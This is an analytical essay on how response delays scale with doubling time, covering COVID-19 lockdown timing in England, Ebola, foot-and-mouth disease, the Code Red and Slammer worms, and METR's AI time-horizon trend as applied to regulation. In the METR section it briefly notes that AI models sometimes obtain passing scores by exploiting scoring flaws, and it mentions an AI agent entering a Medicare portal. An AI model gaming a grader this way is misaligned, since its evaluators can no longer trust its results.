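Piovani and colleagues compared first-wave deaths in 37 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with the dates when those countries banned mass gatherings and closed schools, rather than simulating an epidemic. According to a summary by the University of Washington, each day's delay in banning mass gatherings was associated with 7% more deaths, and each day's delay in closing schools with 4.4% more. Taking both measures a week earlier would have reduced deaths by an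 average of 44%.

| Estimate | Outcome | Weekly factor | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues, England | Cases | 3.9 | 3.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues, England, earlier | Deaths | 1.9 | 7.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues, England, later | Deaths | 2.7 | 4.8 days |
| Columbia, United States | Cases | 2.1 | 6.4 days |
| Columbia, New York area | Cases | 3.7 | 3.7 days |
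| Washington University, St. Louis | Hospital admissions | 3.0 | 4.5 days |
| Piovani and colleagues, 37 countries | Deaths | 1.8 | 8.3 days |

A week's delay multiplied the size of the first wave by roughly 2 to 4. The factor was near the top of that range for single outbreaks with fast growth and lower for national totals, partly because national totals average over places at different stages of the epidemic.

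The lowest figure is also low because Piovani and colleagues considered the timing of only two measures, whereas the simulations of England and the United States shifted the timing of every change that occurred. Their comparison has the advantage of using real events in different countries, but countries that banned gatherings early may have differed in other ways, such as having more warning or a more cautious public.

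Like the estimates for England, the simulations assume that official measures caused the change in behaviour and that people would have complied just as well a week earlier. A Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health review of the Columbia preprint criticises both assumptions, and the Columbia researchers acknowledge the problem with the second. In England, there was a public dispute over a single figure and which measures the model behind it had moved to an earlier date.

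### The 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. In the executive summary, it wrote that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown imposed on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry took the percentage from Ferguson's evidence and the article by Knock and colleagues, and calculated the 23,000 by subtraction.

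In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry with two criticisms, though he did not question its conclusions about the timing of the lockdown. His first criticism was that the wording was too certain, because a model's estimate depends on assumptions as well as data.

Humpherson also objected that the Inquiry described the 23,000 as the effect of bringing the mandatory lockdown forward by a week. Ferguson had since confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March. Humpherson acknowledged that Knock and colleagues had not stated this explicitly in their article.

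In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He said that the main report had more carefully called the figure an estimate of what an earlier lockdown could have achieved, and that the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. He conceded less on the second criticism. He wrote that the article had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position" because the report already explained that models are uncertain. Hallett's finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier rested on all the evidence before her.

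Connah's answer treats a mismatch between two scenarios as uncertainty. In the Inquiry's sentence, the government announces a compulsory lockdown on 16 March instead of the voluntary measures it actually announced that day. In the model, it announces the voluntary measures on about 9 March and the lockdown a week later, which adds a week of distancing. A wider interval around 23,000 would not correct this, because the number is an estimate for the model's scenario, not the Inquiry's.

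Arnold and colleagues estimate that cases would have been 74% lower if both changes in growth had come a week earlier. Moving only the second change, which they attribute to the lockdown, removes a week of growth at about 6% a day instead of a week at 21%. A simple calculation with their growth factors gives a reduction of roughly 40%. By this estimate, nearly half of the 74% reduction comes from moving the voluntary measures earlier.

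### Whether infections were already falling

Even the 40% figure assumes that the lockdown caused infections to start falling. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that new infections in England were falling before the lockdown began. They accept that lockdowns reduce transmission, but dispute that England needed one to reverse the growth in infections.

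Wood and colleagues first argue that cases were bound to rise until a government locked down and then fall, a pattern often cited as evidence that lockdowns worked. Governments lock down as a last resort, so cases are always still rising when they do, and no stronger measure follows. Every wave ends eventually, so the fall comes after the lockdown. Because of the reporting lag, cases and deaths can also still be rising after infections have started falling.

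Wood and colleagues estimated when infections began to fall by working backwards from deaths, which doctors recorded far more consistently than cases. In the distribution they used, half of those who died did so within about 23 days of infection, and 95% died between nine and 59 days after it. A person who died on 10 April could have caught the virus at any time from February to the start of April.

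Early in an epidemic, most deaths come from unusually short illnesses, because the people with longer ones are still alive. It would therefore be wrong to move every death back by 23 days, or by a random draw from the distribution of delays, as one group advising the government did. Wood and colleagues instead looked for a smooth curve of daily infections that reproduced the recorded deaths when they spread each day's infections over the full range of delays. As a check, they gave every inferred infection a random time to death, repeated this 100 times, and compared the simulated daily deaths with the real ones.

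In England the resulting curve peaks before 24 March. Wood had found the same in April 2020 with an earlier version of the method. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) also applies the method to Sweden, which never imposed a full lockdown, and finds that fatal infections there began to fall only a day or two later than in the United Kingdom.

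If infections had surged until 23 March and then collapsed, a method like this could smooth out the sharp turn and put the peak too early. Wood tested for this with artificial data and concluded that his timing was robust. Better support came later from REACT-2, a study that tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms had started. Moving those dates back by 5.8 days, the average time from infection to symptoms, puts the peak slightly earlier still. Some people will have mistaken an earlier cold for COVID-19, but Wood and colleagues calculate that too few did so to explain the fall in infections before lockdown.

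They then applied the method to every country for which they could find reliable data on deaths by exact date: Belgium, Denmark, England, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Scotland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Infections began to fall at the moment of lockdown in only two of the waves they examined, Belgium's first and Italy's second. In the others, the decline began before lockdown or without a full one.

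The evidence from the reproduction number is less clear. It had dropped sharply before every lockdown, but at the first lockdown it was clearly below 1 only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. Elsewhere it was mostly close to 1, meaning the epidemic was roughly level, and in Belgium it was still well above 1. In these other countries, it is harder to say whether the epidemic would have declined by itself.

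Knock and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for England. In their model, infections rise until the eve of the lockdown, and only the national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Wood and colleagues attribute this result to the model's transmission rate, which can change slope only at 12 chosen dates that correspond to government decisions. They argue that R should dip after a real lockdown and then partly recover, because people confined at home soon run out of household members to infect, and a growing share of the remaining infections occurs among key workers, who still meet others. A model that cannot reproduce this dip can instead fit the deaths by placing too many infections just before the lockdown.

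Wood and Wit rebuilt the model so that the trend in the transmission rate could change at any time, and in their version infections peaked before the lockdown. They also reset several other constants to published values and fitted the model by a simpler method, so their result shows that the original's timing depends on modelling choices but does not establish that the 12 dates were the cause.

The English case data do not show whether the lockdown or earlier measures stopped infections from growing, because the lag between infection and a positive test in hospital is uncertain. Arnold and colleagues found that recorded cases turned from growth to decline between 3 and 7 April. If the lag averaged ten days, infections peaked between 24 and 28 March, just after the lockdown began. If it averaged two weeks, they peaked between 20 and 24 March, just before the lockdown or as it began.

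The evidence that infections in England had stopped growing before 24 March seems fairly strong, because data on deaths and on remembered symptoms both support it and have different flaws. How fast infections would have fallen without the lockdown is much less certain. Wood and colleagues concede that lockdowns probably made waves subside more quickly. When Sweden and Switzerland did not lock down, their waves were broader, with several smaller peaks.

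### What an earlier response could have changed

If Wood and colleagues are right, the mandatory order did less to end the first wave, so the delay from 16 to 23 March caused fewer of the deaths than the Inquiry's summary suggested. Their finding also weakens the 23,000 estimate, because Knock and colleagues obtained it by rerunning a model that may have the timing of infections wrong.

The finding that infections peaked before lockdown does not weaken the general case against delay. Infections in England were doubling every three to four days in the first half of March. The advice to isolate at home on 13 March, the distancing announced on the 16th, the closing of pubs on the 20th, or people's own fear may have stopped this growth. Whatever the cause, if all of it had happened a week earlier, the epidemic would have missed a week of its fastest growth and been about a quarter of the size.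 An earlier peak means that the harmful delay took place before 16 March, which makes that period more important relative to the lockdown date.

A government can issue advice or close pubs a week sooner, but it cannot bring forward the news reports and deaths that frightened people into staying at home. If those were the main reason people stayed at home, acting a week earlier would have gained less than a week. World Economic Forum's *Mask mandates and other lockdown policies reduced the spread of COVID-19* (2020) attributes roughly half of the observed change in the growth of cases and deaths in the United States to policy. The other half would have come sooner only if earlier orders had alarmed the public by themselves. That is possible, since an order also tells people that the government thinks the danger is serious, but none of the simulations tests it.

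The estimates for a later response have a separate problem, which is immunity. Most models treat people of the same age as about equally likely to catch the virus. Wood and colleagues point out that the most sociable and most susceptible people tend to catch it first, so that an epidemic runs short of easy targets sooner than those models predict. They describe this with the relation

R = R₀ · S^λ,

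where S is the share of the population still susceptible and λ is 1 if everyone is alike. British government advisers generally used models equivalent to a λ of about 1.2, whereas one estimate for England and Scotland is 2.9. When a fifth of the population has been infected, R has fallen by 23% with the lower value and by 48% with the higher one.

This hardly matters at the size the epidemic had reached by March, and Knock and colleagues agree that immunity played a minimal role in ending the first wave. It would have mattered after another week or two of growth, so their figure of 132,800 deaths for a lockdown one week later is more likely to be too high than their figure for one week earlier is to be too low.

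According to Wood and colleagues, Sweden provided the only first-wave test of how well models could predict an epidemic without a lockdown. Early in 2020, a team at Imperial College predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths there if the whole population practised social distancing short of a full lockdown, the scenario closest to what Sweden did. Fewer than 6,000 people died. The prediction came from a different model than the 23,000 figure did, and Swedes may have distanced more than the scenario assumed. Still, the forecast was too high by a factor of about six, roughly the growth that the English figures would give for nine days of delay.

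## The same delay against slower and faster outbreaks

In the first COVID-19 wave, infections doubled every few days, and a week's delay made the outbreak roughly two to four times as large. If the delay multiplier is right, a week's delay should matter much less when a disease doubles in weeks, and a week should be far too long to wait when a threat doubles in minutes. We can check this against Ebola, foot-and-mouth disease and two computer worms.

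### Ebola in West Africa

The first report of the West African Ebola epidemic, on 22 March 2014, listed 49 cases in Guinea. By 31 August the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, an average of one doubling every 26 days. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which put the doubling time of reported cases at 15 to 20 days in Liberia, 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone, and about 20 days in the two countries combined. With a doubling time of 20 days, a week's delay adds about 27% to the number of cases.

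There was no vaccine, so control depended on isolating patients and burying the dead safely. In the CDC model, the epidemic declines once about 70% of patients are in treatment units or other settings where they infect few people. To estimate the effect of delay, Meltzer and colleagues simulated raising the share of patients in treatment units from 10% to 70%, in steps over 90 days, and then simulated the same expansion starting 30 and 60 days later.

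| Start of the expansion | Most new cases in a day, up to 20 January 2015 |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2014 | 1,335 |
| 23 October 2014 | 4,178 |
| 22 November 2014 | 10,184 |

The first 30 days of delay multiply the peak by 3.1. The formula gives 2.8 for a doubling time of 20 days and 3.2 for 18 days. Thirty days of delay against Ebola therefore did about as much proportional damage as six days against COVID-19 in England. The second 30 days seem to multiply the peak by only 2.4, but the model ended on 20 January. On the latest schedule, only a quarter of patients would have been in treatment units by then, so new cases had probably not yet peaked.

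Slower growth also made the delay quicker to undo. In another scenario, once 70% of patients were isolated, the epidemic shrank nearly as fast as it had grown. The ratio r/s was therefore about 1, so a month's delay added about a month of control measures. In England, by comparison, each day of delay added nearly five days of lockdown.

These scenarios illustrate the formula more than they test it, because they assume that cases would have kept growing at August's rate until the measures took hold. The same assumption produced a projection of about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. If the 8,000 cases expected at the end of September had doubled every 20 days, there would have been more than 70,000 by 3 December. But according to *Projected Treatment Capacity Needs in Sierra Leone*, WHO had received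 reports of over 17,000 by that date, including cases in Guinea.

The model had done well over short periods. Its estimates for mid-September, about two weeks after the last data, were within 9% of the reported numbers in both countries. But the January figure was for a date nearly five months after the last data, and Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months.

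CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the September projection had described what could happen if nobody did anything to slow the spread, and that much had been done since. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reviewing their own agency's work in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, call the projection a worst case and credit the international response with preventing it. Treatment beds were only part of the reason it was avoided. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* estimates that transmission declined in all nine of the worst-affected districts between August and December, while in most of them the supply of beds still lagged behind demand. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) reported a decline by October in the Liberian county that contains the capital. Where growth had already slowed,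 another month of delay would have increased cases much less than threefold.

*Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, 2015) later used the actual course of the epidemic to model each district and separate the effect of additional treatment beds from that of safer burials and changes in behaviour. It estimated that the beds prevented 56,600 cases (95% credible interval 48,300 to 84,500). According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where the researchers worked, the same beds would have prevented another 12,500 cases had they arrived a month earlier. That figure includes unreported cases, and *How Sierra Leone's Ebola outbreaks could have been halved* (World Economic Forum, 2015) puts the reported ones at 7,500, more than half of the 14,000 cases that Sierra Leone recorded.

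By these figures, a month's delay multiplied recorded cases by about 2.2. The formula gives 1.7 to 2 for a doubling time of 30 to 40 days. The two agree reasonably well for a rough comparison, since the 14,000 also includes cases from after the study period. The beds prevented over four times as many cases as delivering them a month earlier would have added to that total. Without extra beds the epidemic would have kept growing for months, whereas earlier delivery removes only one month of growth.

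### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain

Foot-and-mouth disease infects cattle, sheep and pigs. According to *Foot and Mouth Disease and Cryptosporidiosis*, the first case of Britain's 2001 epidemic was discovered on 19 February, in sows at an abattoir in Essex. New cases peaked at 61 a day on 30 March and totalled 2,030 by the end of September, counting each farm or other premises with at least one infected animal as one case. If daily cases rose from one to 61 in 39 days, they doubled about every six and a half days on average.

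Growth slowed steadily over the period that average covers. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* shows that the epidemic's relative growth rate fell in inverse proportion to the time since it began. The doubling time of such an epidemic lengthens in proportion to its age. An epidemic that doubles in 5 days when it is 10 days old needs 10 days to double when it is 20 days old.

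If cases grow with the square of time, the effect of a week's delay depends on when the week falls. Waiting from day 7 to day 14 multiplies cases by 4, while waiting from day 35 to day 42 multiplies them by only 1.44. Under steady exponential growth, both weeks would multiply cases by the same factor.

How the disease travelled may explain some of the slowdown. *The network of sheep movements within Great Britain* attributes the disease's initial spread across the country to the movement of livestock, especially sheep, in which signs of infection are hard to spot. The government closed livestock markets on 22 February. After that, infection presumably spread mostly between nearby farms, and each infected farm has a limited number of neighbours. Slaughtering animals on infected and neighbouring farms will have slowed the spread further.

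Britain closed the markets only three days after identifying the first case. That was about half a doubling time at the epidemic's average growth rate, and more at the faster early rate. By then, infected sheep had already carried the disease across the country. The government could hardly have banned movements because of an outbreak it did not know about, so the most damaging delay was in detection. After the epidemic, Britain began recording livestock movements, which helps officials trace infected animals.

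### Code Red and Slammer

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown measured its spread in *Code-Red* by monitoring unused parts of the internet. The number of infected machines grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30, and at its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

 

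A second worm, Slammer, began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. The paper gives doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red.

Both doubling times seem too long. Each machine infected with Slammer infected about seven others a minute at first, or one every 8.5 seconds. The number of infected machines doubled in less time than that, because new machines started infecting others before the 8.5 seconds were up. With a growth rate r of 7 a minute, the doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 6 seconds. The curve fitted to Code Red has a growth rate of 1.6 an hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes.

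In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly a defence would have had to act against a worm like Code Red. With their settings, infections doubled about every 14 minutes. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections below 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks. They initially assumed that every uninfected machine took part in the defence.

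One defence blocked traffic from each machine known to be infected, much like isolating patients. It had to react within 20 minutes because an infected machine in the simulation took about that long on average to infect another, and blocking it sooner kept the reproduction number below 1. The other defence recognised the worm itself and blocked every copy from then on. It could take up to two hours to react because one warning was enough to stop all further infections.

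The time allowed shrank roughly in proportion to the doubling time. The second defence had 18 minutes to keep infections to 10% against a worm ten times as fast, and two minutes against one 100 times as fast.

A fast response was not enough when the defence had gaps. With filters at the 100 best-connected networks, which covered nearly all routes between vulnerable machines, a worm ten times as fast as the simulated Code Red still infected at least 18% of those machines, even if the filters reacted in under a second. The worm kept spreading along the few open routes, much as an epidemic keeps growing when restrictions leave R above 1.

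The human response was far slower than any of these limits. Moore and colleagues judged from the Code Red outbreak that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. Administrators took 16 days to fix the underlying weakness on most affected machines. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July only because it was programmed to.

Many sites were filtering the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. By then it had infected almost every machine it could, so reacting after 20 minutes instead of an hour would have prevented few infections. The filters still relieved the congestion that infected machines were causing. Once a worm has infected nearly all its targets, each further hour of delay adds another hour of disruption but few new infections.

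### When a decision takes too long

The rule for the trigger level also gives the time available for a response. If a threat has the size x and must stay below a limit L, the response has to take effect within

d < T · log₂(L/x).

A threat takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold and only about 20 to grow a millionfold, so the time available depends mainly on the doubling time. The table compares the delays in this section with the time each threat would take to double ten times at a steady rate.

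| Threat | Doubling time, T | Delay, d | d/T | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, Sierra Leone | 30–40 days | 30 days, later beds | 0.75–1 | 10–13 months |
| Ebola, Liberia and Sierra Leone | 20 days | 30 days, later expansion | 1.5 | 200 days |
| Foot-and-mouth, Britain | 6.5 days on average | 3 days, first case to market closures | 0.5 | 65 days |
| COVID-19, England | 3.6 days | 7 days, later measures | 1.9 | 36 days |
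| Code Red | 26 minutes | 24 hours, routine human response | 55 | 4.3 hours |
| Slammer | 6 seconds | 1 hour, widespread filtering | 600 | 1 minute |

The delays against diseases lasted at most two doubling times. The delays against the worms lasted 55 and 600 doubling times, far more than either worm could complete before it ran out of machines to infect. For the worms, M therefore doesn't measure the effect of delay, and d/T shows only that the response came after the growth had ended.

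Suppose people need a day to notice a threat, agree on a response and carry it out. If the threat can grow a thousandfold before the damage becomes unacceptable, they can respond in time as long as it takes about two and a half hours or more to double. If only three doublings remain when they notice it, the doubling time must be at least eight hours. When a threat grows faster than this, deciding somewhat sooner achieves little. For example, responding to Slammer in ten minutes instead of an hour would still have been too late.

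Against such threats, people have to decide beforehand. Microsoft had released patches for the flaws that both worms exploited, 23 days before Code Red's July outbreak and about six months before Slammer appeared, but too few people had installed them. When Code Red began spreading again on 1 August 2001, it infected about 275,000 machines in the first day, 23% fewer than in July. Moore, Shannon and Brown think this was probably because people had patched machines in the meantime. A worm also spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable, because each attempt to spread is less likely to find one. Reducing the number of vulnerable machines by 23% makes the doubling time about 30% longer.

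The other option is automatic defences, which Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* are necessary against worms this fast. Such a defence acts before anyone can check whether it is right, so a false alarm can cut off healthy machines. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter because little essential traffic relied on the channel it used. If it had used a common service, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. The people who set up an automatic defence have to weigh that risk in advance, without knowing which threat will set it off.

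## How much AI capability grows during a delay

The time horizon of the best AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, takes months to double. COVID-19 took days to double in March 2020, and the Slammer worm took seconds. At METR's latest reported rate, the time horizon grows by about 4.5% during a week's delay and about tenfold during a year's delay. METR measures this growth on test tasks, and if progress in real work is slower, as some company data suggest, the longer delays matter much less.

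### How METR finds the doubling time

METR measures the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. The AI model attempts each task six times. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so reviewers check suspicious runs by hand.

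The curve that METR then fits to the results is logistic, or S-shaped. If a task takes a person the time t, and the model's 50% time horizon is h, then the model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

(h/t)^b,

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the AI model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve of success rate against task length. On that curve, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles, so the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

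METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for each model that set a record when it came out. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months.

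METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. This supports using the delay multiplier, which assumes exponential growth, at least for that period.

### The latest figure and the earlier ones

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time, which it had originally estimated at about seven months. The new estimate for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, or about six and a half months, but more recent models had improved faster.

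METR published another update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reportedly found a doubling every 3.6 months across two sets of tasks. The update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

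| METR's trend | Doubling time | Growth in a week | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 2.5% | × 3.6 |
| Models since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 3.8% | × 6.9 |
| Models since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 5.6% | × 17 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months, or 110 days | 4.5% | × 10 |

The new figure of 110 days lies between the two faster estimates from January. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, which just includes the new figure. It gave no interval for the 89-day estimate, which rests on fewer models. Growth over a year is 4.8-fold if the doubling time is 161 days and 10.7-fold if it is 107 days, so even a fairly well-measured doubling time leaves the effect of a year's delay uncertain by about a factor of two.

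The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The models were mostly the same, but the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also measured how long people took on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

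*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much errors in the human times matter. An error as large as the typical spread between people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same.

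An error that grows with task difficulty would change the slope. For example, if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easier ones. The newest models would then look less capable than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

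A doubling time taken from only two models is much less reliable. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers, David Rein, called the measurement "extremely noisy". GPT-5 had come out six months earlier with a horizon of about three hours. If we take that number as exact, the doubling time could be between six weeks and eight months.

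### A week, six months and a year

If AI models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a week's delay multiplies it by 1.045, a six-month delay by 3.2 and a year's delay by about 10. In March 2020, a week's delay multiplied England's COVID-19 cases by 3.8. The time horizon takes about 30 weeks, or nearly seven months, to grow by that much.

The horizon grows by 4.5% in a week, which is too small a difference for METR to detect, but it doubles in sixteen weeks. Governments seldom lose just one week when they make rules for a new technology. They usually take months or years to consult, draft, negotiate and set starting dates.

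The weekly figure is an average, because capability rises in jumps when companies release new models. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. A week's delay may therefore add nothing, or several months' growth if a major release falls in that week.

The public trend also lags behind the models companies already have. METR publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public, and testing takes at least a week or two, so a developer can be using a model for some time before it appears on METR's chart.

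### Medicare and Illinois

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in that time.

The factor of 1.7 estimates how far AI models in general had advanced by the time the government could take the incident into account. It does not mean that the intrusion became 1.7 times as serious. Some of the 84 days may have been unavoidable, since a company has to discover an incident and establish what happened before reporting it. If that had taken 30 days, the avoidable delay would have been 54 days and the factor 1.4.

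Illinois enacted SB 315, a law on AI, in July 2026, but it doesn't require audits until 2028. During those 17 to 18 months, the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete half the time) would double about five times. Five doublings, over 18 months, would multiply it by 32. If a model had an eight-hour horizon when the law passed, its successors would have a horizon of 256 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work.

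Part of this gap is also unavoidable, because auditors need to develop methods and hire people, and companies have to prepare records. If the preparations take a year, the avoidable delay is about six months, during which the horizon grows by a factor of 3.2. The factor of 32 still matters for audit design, because auditors in 2028 will examine models far more capable than those legislators knew when they wrote the law.

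That calculation assumes the doubling time will stay at 3.6 months until 2028. It could get shorter, since METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The doubling time could also return to the 196 days of earlier years, in which case the horizon would grow about sevenfold in 18 months.

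### A trigger for month-long tasks

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI models reach a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. This limit is only an example, and whether doubling the horizon doubles the harm is a separate question. Under the trigger rule, the government has to start its response while the horizon is still below 160/M hours.

| Time from trigger to working safeguard | M | Highest safe trigger |
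|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 90 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 50 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 16 hours |
| 18 months | 32 | 5 hours |

A government that needs 18 months, as Illinois did between passing SB 315 and requiring audits, would have to start when the horizon reached five hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026, about half a year before SB 315 became law.

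The trigger for a response that takes a year is a horizon of sixteen hours, the longest that METR considered reliable with the tasks it used before the November update. A government using those measurements would have had to act on a reading at the edge of the reliable range.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, contains or touches three of the four triggers in the table. On that evidence alone, a government could not have known whether it was just in time to begin an 18-month response or already too late for one that takes six months. If responding late would do serious harm, the government can compare the trigger with the upper end of the interval instead of the central estimate, though this causes more false alarms.

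Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models had reached a horizon of 30 to 40 hours by November 2026. He inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. If 35 hours is their 50% horizon, they would reach 160 hours after 2.2 more doublings, which would take about eight months. A response that takes a year would arrive about four months late. If the horizon estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the date would move a little over four months earlier or later.

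### Performance on real work

METR warns that AI models do worse on ordinary work than on its tasks. In its original study, they did worse when the instructions or the situation were less tidy. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be unusable, for example because nobody else can maintain it. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no computer can score.

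In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the gap between test tasks and real work is far larger than forecasters had thought, and growing. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI models succeed at tasks inside the companies, he calculated that the models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

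Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly six hours, 41 times higher than the Google figure, and roughly nine hours, 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Forecasters had expected at most a tenfold difference, because an expert who knows a project works much faster than the newcomers whom METR times.

A constant gap between performance in tests and in real work would not change the delay multiplier. If models could always handle tasks only a thirty-third as long in real work as in tests, both horizons would double equally often. The real-work horizon would lag the test horizon by five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for such differences, and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings.

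He writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. This claim gives more reason to doubt METR's trend as a way to estimate how much capability grows during a delay, because it implies a longer doubling time.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. We can use the geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task lengths for the two groups and draw the type of curve METR uses through them.

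On these curves, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months. The 50% horizon grew faster because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks. METR, by contrast, has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks.

The five-month figure is fairly stable, but the 19-month one is fragile. Both groups of tasks are much longer than 16 minutes, so the 80% horizon depends on extending the curve well beyond the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would appear to double in under eight months. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents get better, which would hide some of the improvement.

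The table applies all three doubling times to the same delays.

| Delay | METR's trend (3.6 months) | OpenAI's tasks, 50% success (5 months) | OpenAI's tasks, 80% success (19 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | × 1.045 | × 1.03 | × 1.01 |
| 84 days (Medicare) | × 1.7 | × 1.5 | × 1.1 |
| 6 months | × 3.2 | × 2.3 | × 1.2 |
| 1 year | × 10 | × 5.3 | × 1.5 |
| 18 months (Illinois) | × 32 | × 12 | × 1.9 |

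The choice of trend hardly matters for a one-week delay, because all three growth factors are close to 1, but it matters a lot for the Illinois audits. On METR's trend, the time horizon of the models that auditors face will be 32 times as long as when the law passed. On the slowest trend, it will be not quite twice as long.

If Naam is right about both the level and the growth of AI capability, models would also take far longer to reach a time horizon of 160 hours. Starting from 16 minutes at 80% success, they need a little over nine doublings, which would take nearly three years at METR's rate, nearly four years if each doubling takes five months, and more than 14 years if each takes 19 months.

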